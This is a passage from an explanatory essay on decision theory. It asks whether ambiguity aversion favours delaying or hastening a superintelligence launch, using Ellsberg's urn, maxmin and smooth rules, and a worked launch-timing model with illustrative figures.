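# Does ambiguity aversion favor delaying or accelerating a risky AI transition?

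## The timing choice and what ambiguity aversion is

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that outperforms people in practically every field, including scientific research and strategy. Several companies are trying to build it, but nobody has yet. It could kill or permanently disempower everyone, and it could also remove many of the dangers people now face. A society able to build it has to choose when to launch it. Waiting gives engineers more time to make the system safe, but it also exposes people for longer to other threats that could destroy them, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

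If planners knew the size of each danger, they could calculate the best date to launch superintelligence. They do not, and there are no earlier launches from which to estimate the odds. Most people would rather bet on a chance they know than on one they have to guess, a preference economists call ambiguity aversion. This preference alone does not settle whether to delay, because waiting also has unknown odds, even though launching looks like the most uncertain option.

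Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease. Without surgery, the patient faces a small daily risk of death that accumulates. Surgery carries a much larger immediate risk, but a patient who survives it gains many more years in better health. A more skilful surgeon may become available later, but the patient may die before then. Bostrom offers the comparison as a correction to writers who liken building superintelligence to Russian roulette, which anyone can safely decline to play.

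How well the comparison holds depends on how deadly the disease is. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, so for him the disease includes ordinary deaths, about 170,000 a day. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival would count only dangers to civilization as a whole. That makes the disease much less deadly and gives the patient less reason to hurry.

### State risks and step risks

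The surgery analogy rests on a distinction that Bostrom drew in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state risk comes with being in a certain situation and accumulates for as long as the situation lasts. A step risk comes with the change from one situation to another, and its size does not generally depend on how long the change takes. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *State vs. step risk* gives an asteroid strike as an example of a state risk, since without any effort to deflect asteroids, one of a given size is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. The entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest case of a step risk.

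Delay affects state risks and step risks differently. Every year spent in a dangerous state adds to the total danger, so there is always some reason to leave it sooner. A step risk gives no default reason to hurry or to wait. Delaying a dangerous step helps only if the step becomes safer in the meantime, and the hope is that safety research will do this for superintelligence. A successful launch would also reduce the state risks, since, as Bostrom points out, a superintelligent system on humanity's side could help avert wars and counter new bioweapons. A year of delay therefore makes the launch somewhat safer but adds another year of exposure to every other risk.

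People disagree about how risky it is to wait. According to *Superintelligence 27*, the notes of an online reading group, Bostrom judged in his 2014 book that the state risks of the world before AI were low compared with the step risk from AI. The notes also record objections by Kenzi Amodei, who raised the Great Filter, the hypothesis that something stops almost all life from growing into a civilization visible across space. If that obstacle is still ahead of humanity and is not AI, the present state is more dangerous than it looks. By 2026 Bostrom expected the ongoing risk to rise as powerful technologies other than AI emerge.

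The EA Forum's entry contains an argument for the opposite view, which is that most existential risk is human-made and human-made risks tend to be step risks, so most of the danger lies in taking new steps rather than staying put. But the premise that human-made risks are mostly step risks is weak. Nuclear weapons are human-made, and the danger from them accumulates every year that countries keep them.

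The *background hazard* is the yearly rate of catastrophe from all the state risks together, and the *transition risk* is the probability that the launch itself causes an irreversible catastrophe. Nobody knows either number, whereas a roulette player knows the odds and is uncertain only about the outcome.

### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg gave ambiguity its technical meaning in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), which described situations where many reasonable people deliberately violate the standard theory of rational choice. His best-known example is an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red. The other sixty are black or yellow in a proportion the player does not know, and could all be the same color.

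The player first chooses between winning $100 if the next ball is red and winning $100 if it is black. Most people choose the bet on red. The player then chooses between winning $100 if the ball is red or yellow and winning $100 if it is black or yellow. Most people now choose the bet on black or yellow.

Each choice looks sensible, but no single set of probabilities fits both. Someone who prefers red to black in the first choice must think black is less likely than red. In the other choice, both bets win on yellow, so someone who prefers "black or yellow" must think black is *more* likely than red. The player knows the exact odds of both favored bets, which are one in three for red and two in three for black or yellow. The chance of winning on black could be anything from zero to two thirds. The midpoint of that range is one third, and the player has no reason to suspect that the urn is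 short of black balls, yet most people still prefer the known one-third chance on red.

Ambiguity aversion is different from risk aversion, which is a dislike of gambles even when the odds are known. Bostrom illustrates risk aversion with a coin flip in which heads doubles a person's remaining lifespan and tails means immediate death. Few people would accept it, even though they know the odds. Risk aversion cannot explain the choices at the urn, because every bet there pays either $100 or nothing, so the better bet is the one with the higher chance of winning, however much a player dislikes risk. A person can therefore be very cautious about known gambles and indifferent to ambiguity, or the other way round.

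Here, *risk* means uncertainty with known probabilities and *ambiguity* means uncertainty with unknown probabilities. Machina and Siniscalchi's survey of the field, *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (2013), calls people ambiguity neutral if they are indifferent within each pair of bets, and ambiguity loving if they prefer the bets with unknown odds. Ellsberg tied ambiguity to the amount, type, reliability and "unanimity" of a person's information. Disagreement among experts can therefore create ambiguity even when every expert gives a probability, as is the case with transition risk.

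### Two rules for choosing when the odds are unknown

The urn shows that people care about unknown odds, but a planner needs a procedure. Two have become standard.

The *maxmin rule* goes back to ideas of Ellsberg and others, and Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave it its axioms in 1989. The decision maker starts with a set of probability distributions and does not claim to know which is right. For each option, they work out the expected value under every distribution in the set and keep the lowest. They then choose the option whose lowest value is highest. In symbols, the value of an option f is

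M(f) = min over π in C of E_π[U(f)]

where C is the set of distributions the decision maker cannot rule out, π is one of them, U is the value of an outcome, and E_π is the average taken with the probabilities in π.

A player who follows the maxmin rule values the bet on black as if the urn held no black balls, and the bet on "red or yellow" as if all sixty unknown balls were black. These assumptions contradict each other because each option has its own worst case under the rule. Following the rule is therefore different from picking one pessimistic scenario and planning for it.

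The rule rests on a preference for hedging. Suppose a player tosses a coin to decide whether to bet on black or on yellow. The chance of winning is then exactly one third, however many of the balls are black, because any shortage of black balls is a surplus of yellow ones. One of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms is that a decision maker who finds two bets equally good should never think a random mixture of them worse than either one.

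The *smooth rule* is gentler. Under the model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, the decision maker does attach weights to the possible distributions. They calculate the option's expected value under each one, pass the results through a curve, and average:

S(f) = E_μ[φ(E_π[U(f)])]

Here μ is the set of weights on the distributions and φ is the curve. If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary averaging and the decision maker is neutral towards ambiguity. If φ flattens as it rises, bad results pull the average down more than good ones lift it, and the decision maker is ambiguity averse.

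Klibanoff and colleagues stress that this form has the advantage of separating how much ambiguity there is, captured by μ, from how much the person minds it, captured by φ. For a given set of distributions, the smooth rule approaches the maxmin rule as ambiguity aversion, in their sense, becomes infinite.

Machina and Siniscalchi apply both rules to Ellsberg's bets, counting $100 as 1 and nothing as 0. For the smooth rule, they assume the sixty unknown balls are equally likely to be all black or all yellow, and they use the square root as the curve.

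| $100 if the ball is | Chance of winning | Value, maxmin rule | Value, smooth rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.577 |
| black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 | 0.408 |
| red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 | 0.789 |
| black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.816 |

Both rules yield the common choices of red over black and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". The margins differ, and under the smooth rule the second preference is only slight.

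The same arithmetic applies to a launch whose transition risk is either 0% or 40%, each equally likely. An ambiguity-neutral planner, who averages over the possibilities and maximizes ordinary expected value, treats this like a known risk of 20%. A planner who follows the smooth rule with a square-root curve treats it like a known risk of about 21%, and one who follows the maxmin rule treats it like a known risk of 40%. So unless the rule is specified, "ambiguity aversion" can mean anything from a small correction to a doubling of the effective risk.

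Each rule has a weakness when applied to something like superintelligence. The maxmin rule's result depends almost entirely on which probability distributions go into the set. A planner who cannot rule out that doom is certain will value an immediate launch at zero, whatever else they believe. Ellsberg suggested taking a weighted average of the value under the planner's best estimate and the value in the worst case, with more weight on the estimate the more the planner trusts it. This avoids the extreme result, but the planner still has to decide which possibilities count as reasonable.

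The smooth rule needs weights on the possible distributions, and it is hard to see where these would come from. In the urn example, someone can open the urn and count the balls, so a bet on the mixture makes sense. Machina and Siniscalchi note that outside such settings a person's choices may not reveal the weights and the curve separately. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, provide a newer foundation for the rule and study the special case in which the decision maker believes data could in principle recover the true probabilities. That belief is plausible for asteroid strikes but much less so for a launch that happens once, because a success would be consistent with a transition risk of either 1% or 60%.

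Whether ambiguity aversion is wise or mistaken is a separate dispute. Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms the urn choices violate, also made choices that violated them when Ellsberg tested him.

### A model of the launch date

To see what either rule implies for timing, one has to write down what a launch date is worth. Let T be the number of years from now until the launch. A simple expression for the value of choosing T is

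W(T) = u(1 − e^(−δT))/δ + e^(−δT)(1 − p0·e^(−rT))V

The symbols are as follows, with invented figures to show how the expression works.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative figure |
|---|---|---|
| T | launch date, in years from now | chosen by the planner |
| δ | background hazard: yearly rate of catastrophe from everything else before the launch | 0.5% a year |
| p0 | transition risk if the launch happened today | 20% |
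| r | risk-reduction rate: yearly proportional rate at which waiting lowers the transition risk | 10% a year |
| u | present value flow: the value of one year of life before the launch | 1 |
| V | post-transition value: what the future is worth after a successful launch, in years of present life | 1,000 |

Because the hazards act continuously, the chance that no background catastrophe has happened by year T is e^(−δT), where e is about 2.718. With a hazard δ of 0.5% a year, that chance is 95% after ten years and 78% after fifty. The part of the expression before the plus sign adds up the value of the years before the launch, each weighted by the chance that civilization still exists. At this hazard, ten years of waiting count for about 9.75 years.

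The term after the plus sign is the value of the launch. To receive V, humanity has to survive until the launch and then survive the launch. The transition risk at date T is p(T) = p0·e^(−rT), which starts at p0 and shrinks by the same proportion each year, and the chance that the launch succeeds is 1 − p(T). In the example, the risk falls from 20% today to 7.4% after ten years and 0.13% after fifty.

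In this example, launching today is worth 800, launching in ten years 891, and launching in fifty years 822. Ten years of safety work is worth the wait. By year fifty the launch is nearly safe, but there is more than a one-in-five chance that nobody is left to carry it out.

The years after a catastrophe from either source have zero value, but the years lived before it still count. This assumption leaves out futures worse than extinction and disasters from which civilization recovers. It also treats extinction by pandemic and extinction by AI as equally bad, which not everyone would accept.

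The value V depends heavily on whose interests count. For people now alive, Bostrom puts average remaining life expectancy at 40 years without superintelligence, and at about 1,400 years if medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. In his version of the problem, each person's ordinary chance of dying, roughly one in forty a year, takes the place of δ. Counting all future generations would make V so large that the years before the launch hardly matter. Setting u to 0 represents that view, and the best date is then the one with the highest chance of reaching a good future.

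The model also treats the launch as a single irreversible event, although AI may well arrive gradually. Bostrom makes the same simplification, arguing that a discrete launch shows the structure of the problem more clearly and that the considerations should carry over to messier cases. This seems reasonable for studying how the dangers trade off against each other, but it is a less reliable guide to policy, because a government might deploy a system partially, learn from it and pull back. Holding δ and r constant is another simplification, since research can stall and the world can become more dangerous.

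Each launch date is like a bet on the urn, and the true values of p0, r, δ and V are like the unknown mixture of balls. No launch date has known odds, as the bet on red does. The value of launching today is (1 − p0)V, which does not depend on δ or r, so a planner who launches now gambles mainly on the transition risk. A planner who waits is less exposed to that risk but also gambles on the background hazard and on how quickly safety research reduces the transition risk.

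Pessimism therefore doesn't always favor waiting. If p0 in the example rises from 20% to 50%, launching today is worth 500 and launching in ten years is worth 786, so pessimism about the launch strengthens the case for waiting. If p0 stays at 20% but the background hazard rises to 2% a year, launching today is still worth 800 while launching in ten years drops to 768, so pessimism about the rest of the world reverses the choice. Each unknown quantity has its own worst case, and a planner who is unsure about all of them has to work out which date each worst case favors, and which worst cases should count when they favor different dates.

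## How pessimism about each single quantity moves the best date

If a planner knows every quantity in the model except one, the maxmin rule is easy to apply, because the same end of the unknown range is worst for every launch date. At Ellsberg's urn, by contrast, each bet had its own worst case. A higher transition risk lowers the value of every date, and a higher background hazard, slower safety progress or a less valuable future never raises the value of any date. The planner therefore acts as if the worst value in the range were true, so the effect of ambiguity aversion depends on how the best date changes as the unknown quantity gets worse.

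### When another year of waiting stops being worthwhile

The simplest case is the one in which only the long run counts, so u is 0. Binder made this assumption in a 2021 model that Bostrom lists among the earlier work on timing. The planner then maximizes the chance of reaching a good future, which is the chance of surviving until the launch times the chance that it succeeds:

e^(−δT)(1 − p(T))

Consider a planner who could launch now and is thinking about waiting one more year. The extra year lowers the transition risk by about r·p(T). It also carries a chance δ of a background catastrophe, but this costs the planner something only if the launch would have succeeded, which has probability 1 − p(T). Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain exceeds the loss:

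r·p(T) > δ(1 − p(T))

Moving the terms in p(T) to one side gives

p(T) > δ/(δ + r)

The planner should therefore wait while the transition risk is above δ/(δ + r) and launch when it reaches that level. Because p(T) only falls, it crosses the threshold at most once, so there is a single best date. Setting p0·e^(−rT) equal to the threshold and solving for T gives

T* = (1/r)·ln(p0(δ + r)/δ)

If this number is negative, the transition risk is already below the threshold and the best date is today.

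The threshold is the highest transition risk at which a planner should launch, and it does not depend on how dangerous a launch would be today. In Binder's example, the risk falls by 10% a year and the background hazard is 0.1% a year, so the threshold is 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

The assumption that only the long run counts also implies that even a launch that will probably fail is better than never launching. With any constant background hazard, humanity eventually dies out if it never launches.

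Suppose the transition risk is 20% today and falls at a rate of 5% a year, while the background hazard is 0.2% a year. These values are illustrations, not estimates, and the dates below are calculated from them with the formula. The transition risk reaches the threshold of 0.002/0.052, or 3.8%, after 33 years. Launching then gives a 90% chance of a good future, compared with 80% for launching today.

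Launching after either 20 or 50 years gives a chance of 89%, so missing the best date by well over a decade lowers the chance by about one percentage point. Someone who thinks the future is astronomically valuable may still care a great deal about that point, but whether to wait 33 years or 40 matters much less than whether to wait at all.

### Pessimism about the launch itself

If the transition risk today, p0, is 50% instead of 20%, the best date moves from year 33 to year 51. The threshold stays at 3.8%, so the planner accepts the same final risk but takes longer to reach it. Each doubling of p0 delays the best date by the time safety work takes to halve the risk, about 14 years at this rate.

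People who say that ambiguity aversion favors delay usually have this case in mind, and in the model they are right. But the delay is finite as long as the planner believes that safety work will keep reducing the risk. Even if a launch today were certain to fail, the best date would be 65 years away, because a risk that starts at 100% and falls by 5% a year reaches 3.8% by then.

How much later an ambiguity-averse planner launches depends on the decision rule. In the earlier example, where transition risk today is either 0% or 40%, an ambiguity-neutral planner waits 33 years and a maxmin planner waits 47. A planner who follows the smooth rule with a square-root curve waits only about five months longer than the neutral planner. The extra wait is short because three decades of safety work reduce the risk in the bad case from 40% to under 8%, so the two possibilities differ much less than they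 do today and extra caution changes little.

### Pessimism about everything else

Raising the background hazard from 0.2% to 1% a year brings the best date forward from 33 years away to 3.6. The planner then accepts a transition risk of almost 17%, because each year of waiting is five times as dangerous. At a hazard of 1.25% a year or more, the best date is today. Halving the hazard from 0.2% to 0.1% delays the best date to 46 years from now.

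A maxmin planner who is unsure only about the background hazard therefore launches earlier than one who uses a middle estimate. The same rule led the planner to wait longer when the transition risk was unknown.

If we replace δ with Bostrom's rate of ordinary deaths, 2.5% a year, and safety progress is 5% a year, the threshold is about one in three, so a launch with a 20% transition risk should go ahead at once.

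The background hazard also differs between decision makers. Binder points out that most governments care more about their own survival, or that of their people and ideals, than about humanity's. A government that fears being destroyed in a nuclear war may face a much higher background hazard than humanity does. If it puts the hazard at 1% a year in Binder's example, its threshold is 9%, nine times the risk that would be best for humanity.

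Binder concludes that spreading a safety technique could make the world more dangerous by lowering the transition risk to a level that a selfish government accepts but humanity should not. This conclusion is doubtful within the model, because a government that accepts a 9% risk will launch when the risk falls to 9%, with or without the technique. If the technique immediately cuts the risk to 5%, the government launches sooner but at a lower risk. Binder's worry is stronger if something else would have stopped the government in the meantime, such as a treaty or a more careful country launching first.

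A constant δ also fits some dangers better than others. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that delaying superintelligence not only lets state risks accumulate but also exposes humanity to the step risks of other new technologies, which could arrive before a superintelligent system can help manage them. Step risks are concentrated in short periods, while a constant yearly rate spreads them evenly over time. The constant rate therefore understates a planner's reason to launch before a particular dangerous technology that they expect in, say, fifteen years.

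### Pessimism about safety research

As the assumed risk-reduction rate falls, the best date first moves later and then sharply earlier. The other values below are unchanged.

| Risk-reduction rate (r) | Best date | Transition risk at launch | Chance of a good future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | 15 years | 1.0% | 96.1% |
| 10% a year | 23 years | 2.0% | 93.6% |
| 5% a year | 33 years | 3.8% | 90.0% |
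| 2.5% a year | 40 years | 7.4% | 85.5% |
| 1% a year | 18 years | 16.7% | 80.3% |
| 0.8% a year or less | now | 20% | 80.0% |

Slower safety research has two opposing effects on the best date. It delays the date because the transition risk takes longer to fall to any given level. But it also raises the threshold δ/(δ + r), because each year of waiting adds less safety for the same exposure to other dangers, so the planner stops waiting at a higher level of risk.

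At moderate rates the first effect is stronger. As r falls from 20% to 2.5%, the planner still thinks most of the transition risk is worth removing, and removing it takes longer. Below about 2.3% a year the second effect is stronger. At 1%, the first year of waiting lowers the transition risk by 0.2 percentage points but adds 0.16 points through the background hazard, so waiting barely helps. At 0.8% the two amounts are equal, and below that waiting increases the total risk.

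Bostrom finds the same pattern when he counts only people now alive. Very fast and very slow safety progress both favor an early launch, while intermediate rates favor the longest delays.

The table also shows that a long delay can achieve little. At a rate of 1% a year, an 18-year delay raises the chance of a good future by about a third of a percentage point, while a shorter delay at 20% a year raises it by 16 points.

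The best date for an ambiguity-averse planner depends heavily on the lowest rate the planner considers possible. Suppose the planner thinks r is between 2.5% and 10% a year. The maxmin rule uses 2.5%, so the planner waits 40 years, longer than at any other rate in the range. If the planner cannot rule out a rate of 0.8%, the same rule leads to an immediate launch.

Uncertainty about the rate also matters for a planner who is neutral towards ambiguity. Suppose r is either 0 or 10% a year, each equally likely, and the planner will not find out which before launching. The best date is then 17 years away, because the planner should average the outcomes under the two rates, and waiting achieves nothing if r is 0. Using the average rate of 5% would wrongly put the best date 33 years away. A maxmin planner launches today, because in the worst case safety research does not work, so ambiguity aversion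 favors speed in this example.

That worst case is hard to exclude. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026), an economic model of how an AI company could be made to slow down, notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the yearly or monthly chance of catastrophe. There is reason to think safety research is becoming more productive, since better AI models help with it, but a maxmin planner needs a lower limit on r, which this does not provide.

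### Pessimism about the future after a launch

So far the post-transition value V has not affected the best date. When u is 0, V multiplies the whole expression for the value of a launch date, so doubling V doubles the value of every date and leaves their order unchanged. A planner who cares only about the long run can therefore be unsure whether the future is worth a thousand years of present life or a trillion and still choose the same date.

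V matters as soon as the years before the launch count for something. Each year of waiting now brings a benefit of u in addition to the safety gain, so waiting is worthwhile as long as

r·p(T)·V + u > δ(1 − p(T))V

Dividing by V and rearranging, the planner should launch when

p(T) = (δ − u/V)/(δ + r)

The new term u/V lowers the threshold, so the planner waits for a safer launch. Setting u to 1, V to 1,400 years and δ to the ordinary death rate gives Bostrom's formula. The dates below use the original illustrative values, with u set to 1.

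| Post-transition value (V), in years of present life | Transition risk at launch | Best date |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited, or u = 0 | 3.8% | 33 years |
| 10,000 | 3.7% | 34 years |
| 1,000 | 1.9% | 47 years |
| 600 | 0.6% | 69 years |
| 500 or less | none is low enough | never |

The cutoff is 500 because, at a background hazard of 0.2% a year, a world that never launches lasts 500 years on average. If a successful launch is worth no more than that, the planner gains nothing by taking any risk to launch.

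Pessimism about V therefore always favors delay, and can favor never launching. Optimism has much less effect, since even an unlimited V brings the date forward only to 33 years. Bostrom also observes that once life after a launch is attractive enough, making it better hardly changes the date, and the planner's main concern is to reach it at all.

A low V can also remove the reversal in the previous table. If V is 1,000, an immediate launch is still best once safety research is slow enough, but r has to fall to 0.3% a year, compared with 0.8% when the present does not count. If V is 600, the reversal disappears. The best date is 197 years away when r is 1%, and it keeps getting later as research slows. Even a planner who expects no safety progress would rather enjoy the present than take a 20% risk for a future of that value.

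In general, a planner who expects almost no safety progress chooses between launching now and never launching. Launching now is better if p0 is below 1 − u/(δV). When u is 0, this condition holds unless the launch is certain to fail, which is why the reversal looks so strong in the long-run case. Whether hopeless safety research is a reason to hurry or to stop therefore depends partly on how good the present is compared with the future, and partly on how long the present would last.

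### What the formula assumes

The formula treats safety progress as steady. Bostrom expects it to be uneven, with moderate progress while researchers can only study weaker systems, a burst when they can examine the real one, and a slowdown after they have solved the easier problems. The condition for waiting one more year can then mislead, because slow progress today is a reason to launch now only if the planner also expects progress to stay slow. Suppose the transition risk falls by 0.5% a year for five years, then by 30% a year for three years while engineers study a nearly finished system, and then by 0.5% a year again. In the first year, waiting does more harm than good, so a planner who looked only one year ahead would launch immediately, with an 80% chance of a good future. A planner who waited eight years would have a 91% chance.

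The formula also assumes that a single planner chooses the date. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two rival states, each deciding whether to pause or race based on what the other does. In some of its scenarios, both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each fears pausing while the other races ahead to a risky victory. In another, the leading state pauses on its own because it fears a catastrophe and has a high chance of winning anyway. A state that expects a careless rival to launch in five years cannot choose a date 33 years away, whatever it thinks the risks are.

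Finally, these results assume that the planner fixes the date at the start and learns nothing afterwards. This assumption matters most for the maxmin planner. If she launches today because safety research might be useless, she gives up the chance to spend two years finding out whether it is. A maxmin planner who intends to wait 47 years because the transition risk might be 40% may see strong evidence within a decade that the risk is much lower. Bostrom notes that when tests can provide such evidence, the planner should choose a policy for responding to it instead of a single launch date.

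### A background hazard that rises as AI advances

The formula also keeps the background hazard constant, although the development of AI may itself raise it. Bostrom describes how AI systems just short of superintelligence could help more people build bioweapons, make large swarms of autonomous drones possible, destabilize politics, or raise the stakes between rival powers enough to trigger a major war. These systems could also lower death rates through medical breakthroughs, but he thinks this would take longer, since new treatments need clinical trials and worldwide distribution. If the hazard changes suddenly around that time, he expects it to rise.

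When δ changes over time, the condition for waiting one more year is the same, except that it uses that year's hazard. A rising hazard raises the threshold while the transition risk falls towards it, so the two meet earlier. If the hazard starts at 0.2% a year and grows by 5% a year, the best date moves from 33 years to 17, and the planner accepts a transition risk of 8.6% instead of 3.8%. If the hazard stays at 0.2% for ten years and then jumps to 1%, the best date is just before the jump. The transition risk has fallen to 12% by then, which is too high to accept at the old hazard but well below the threshold at the new one.

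Gan works out a monthly version of this trade-off for a company whose AI systems are becoming more capable. The value of pausing development for a month is

v = mA − w

where m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, measured by roughly how large a share of all later danger it removes, A is the total danger still ahead, and w is the danger of standing still, which comes from the AI systems already in use. Gan identifies this as the same condition as in Binder's and Bostrom's models. The gain mA corresponds to r·p(T) and the loss w to the background hazard, except that here the hazard comes from AI.

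The numbers come from a scenario that begins with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends 18 months later with AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Without a slowdown, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. At the start, m is 0.086 and A is 1.386, so a month's pause lowers the danger ahead by about 0.119. The pause adds only 0.002, about a fiftieth as much, because the systems in use are still weak.

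The advantage of pausing shrinks as the systems improve, and after month 15.9 a further pause increases the total danger. By then, each month of using the systems carries a large risk, and less future danger remains for new safety knowledge to reduce. If the company also moves the computing power it had used to make its systems more capable into safety research during the pause, pausing remains worthwhile until month 16.7. If it uses all its computing power to serve customers instead, pausing stops being worthwhile at month 14.8.

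Gan takes the inputs from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios of AI development, and calls them illustrations, so these months are not forecasts. The turning point comes late largely because the scenario assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. If the danger built up more evenly, the turning point would be different. The underlying pattern holds as long as more capable systems are more dangerous to have around and safety research doesn't become productive enough later to make up for this.

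A society that stops AI development while its systems are weak therefore faces a low hazard during the wait, and a long delay may be worthwhile. If it instead keeps improving its systems and postpones only the final launch, the hazard rises as it waits, and the same pessimism about the background danger gives it a reason to launch soon. But after an early stop, researchers would have only the weaker systems to study, and their findings may not carry over to the stronger ones.

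## Which worst case dominates when several quantities are unknown

A real planner is unsure about all four quantities at once. Pessimism about the transition risk or about the future after a launch favors waiting, pessimism about the rest of the world favors hurrying, and pessimism about safety research can favor either. The overall effect of ambiguity aversion then depends on which of these effects is strongest, and on whether the planner treats the quantities as separate or thinks certain values go together.

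No published paper appears to have applied an ambiguity-averse rule to the launch date of superintelligence. The dates below are original calculations from the model using invented inputs, and no outside reviewer has checked them. Bostrom planned to analyze timing with the aim of minimizing existential risk, which corresponds to setting u to 0, but left it for future work.

The closest papers address a different unknown, which is what industry learns. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for the regulation with the best worst-case result when a company is scaling up a risky, irreversible technology. The best regulation is a cap on how fast the technology may grow, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The regulator is unsure what the company learns and wants, but assigns a probability to the technology being harmful. They also consider a version in which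 harms become fixable over time, but take the rate, the counterpart of r, as given. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) also concerns a regulator who does not know how industry will learn, and recommends a fixed tax on risky research and a hard limit on experimentation.

There is also less finance research on ambiguity about a shock's hazard rate than on ambiguity about an asset's average return, according to *Optimal portfolio choice under green transition timing risk* (2026), which studies investors who do not know when a shock will come.

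### The worst corner

Suppose the planner gives a range for each quantity and considers every combination of values within the ranges possible. As long as V is positive, the worst end of each range is the same at every launch date, just as when only one quantity is unknown, so

lowest value of date T = W(T) at the highest p0, highest δ, lowest r and lowest V

The maxmin planner chooses the date with the highest such value, which is simply the best date for that corner of the ranges.

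When only the long run counts, V drops out and the planner waits only if the transition risk today is above the threshold δ/(δ + r). Multiplying out and rearranging gives

r·p0/(1 − p0) > δ

with every quantity at its worst value. The fraction p0/(1 − p0) is the odds of a failed launch. It is 0.25 for a transition risk of 20%, 1 for a risk of 50%, and 9 for a risk of 90%.

The planner waits if the index r·p0/((1 − p0)δ) is above 1. Pessimism multiplies the odds p0/(1 − p0) by one factor, multiplies δ by a second factor and divides r by a third factor. If the product of the factors for δ and r exceeds the factor for the odds, the index falls, and pessimism pushes the planner towards launching now.

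The illustrative values used earlier, a transition risk of 20%, a background hazard of 0.2% a year and a risk-reduction rate of 5% a year, give an index of 6.25 and a best launch date 33 years away. Suppose the planner treats these as best estimates but cannot rule out a transition risk of 50%, a hazard of 1% a year or a risk-reduction rate of 1% a year. At the worst-case values, the odds of failure are four times as high, the hazard is five times as high and the risk-reduction rate is a fifth as high. The index falls to 6.25 × 4/25 = 1, and the planner launches at once. Pessimism about the transition risk alone would have delayed the launch to year 51.

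The index shows whether to wait but not how long. Halving r from 5% to 2.5% halves the index but lengthens the best wait from 33 years to 40.

An early launch would fit what Alvarez and Christensen (2019), in *A Solvable Two-dimensional Optimal Stopping Problem in the Presence of Ambiguity*, describe as conventional wisdom in economics, that ambiguity speeds up a decision by lowering the value of waiting. They also show that when several factors are uncertain, the worst case affects the rate at which the decision maker discounts the future. In the launch model δ has a similar role, since a higher hazard lowers the value of everything that comes later. But the conventional wisdom fits best when the payoff from acting now is known. The payoff from launching today is unknown, and ambiguity about p0 lowers the value of launching today more than the value of a later, safer launch.

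### Small changes in the bounds

The maxmin date is very sensitive to the limits of the ranges. The table gives the date for several corners, still with u set to 0, and the chance of a good future if that corner is true.

| Highest p0 | Highest δ | Lowest r | Maxmin date | Chance at that date | Chance if launched now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1% | now | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 1% | 2% | 20 years | 54% | 50% |
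| 50% | 0.5% | 1% | 41 years | 54% | 50% |
| 90% | 1% | 2% | 50 years | 41% | 10% |
| 90% | 1% | 1% | 59 years | 28% | 10% |
| 90% | 1% | 0.1% | now | 10% | 10% |

The top two rows differ only in the lowest risk-reduction rate. At 1% a year, safety work takes 69 years to halve the transition risk, and at 2% it takes 35. Both rates are slow, and it is hard to imagine evidence that would rule out one but not the other, yet the planner launches immediately at one and waits two decades at the other.

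The difference between these two rows matters less than the dates suggest. If r is 2%, waiting 20 years raises the chance of a good future only from 50% to 54%. The choice of date matters much more in the rows with a transition risk of 90%, where waiting 50 years at the same r raises that chance by 31 percentage points.

### When the present counts

At the corner where p0 is 50% and δ and r are both 1%, the planner launches now only because u is 0, which means years before the launch don't count. If they do count, pessimism about V gives the planner a reason to wait. The planner waits 10.5 years if the lowest V is 1,000 years of present life, and 69 years if it is 200. If it is 100, the planner never launches, because at a hazard of 1% a year the present world lasts 100 years on average.

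Pessimism about the background hazard, by contrast, favors launching. Suppose the planner still allows V to be as low as 100 but cannot rule out a hazard of 2% a year. At that rate the present world would last only 50 years on average, and the best launch date is 41 years away instead of never. So a planner who counts the present should refuse ever to launch only if it is confident that the world is fairly safe without superintelligence, as well as doubtful about the future with it.

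A maxmin planner who cannot rule out a negative V will never launch, whatever the other ranges are. A negative V means that the future after a launch that counts as successful would be worse than no future at all, for instance because a permanent worldwide tyranny follows. Never launching is worth at least zero, so the planner prefers it. (A high p0 is no longer the worst case here, since a catastrophe would be better than such a success, but this does not change the choice.) V is an average over everything that could follow a success, so the possibility of tyranny isn't enough to make it negative. The planner must take seriously a view on which the bad futures outweigh the good ones.

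A failed launch could also be worse than extinction, which the model has so far ignored. Let L be how much worse, in the same units as V. With u at 0, the launch threshold becomes

p(T) = (δ/(δ + r))·(V/(V + L))

If a failure is as bad as a success is good, the threshold halves. At the corner where the planner would otherwise launch now, the threshold falls from 50% to 25% and the launch moves to year 69. Unlike a negative V, a bad failure never completely rules out launching, as long as safety work keeps reducing the chance of failure.

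### Two rival accounts

Combining the worst value of every quantity can produce a view that nobody holds, because someone who gives a high estimate for one danger may give a low one for another.

In this example, two accounts agree that the transition risk falls by 5% a year, and u is 0. In account A, superintelligence is the main danger, with a transition risk of 50% today and a background hazard of only 0.2% a year. In account B, the world is dangerous even without superintelligence, with a transition risk of 10% today and a background hazard of 2% a year. The best date for the transition is 51 years away if A is true, and today if B is true.

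| Launch date | Chance of a good future under A | Chance under B |
|---|---|---|
| now | 50% | 90% |
| 10.9 years | 69% | 76% |
| 13.5 years | 73% | 73% |
| 35.1 years | 85% | 49% |
| 51.3 years | 87% | 36% |

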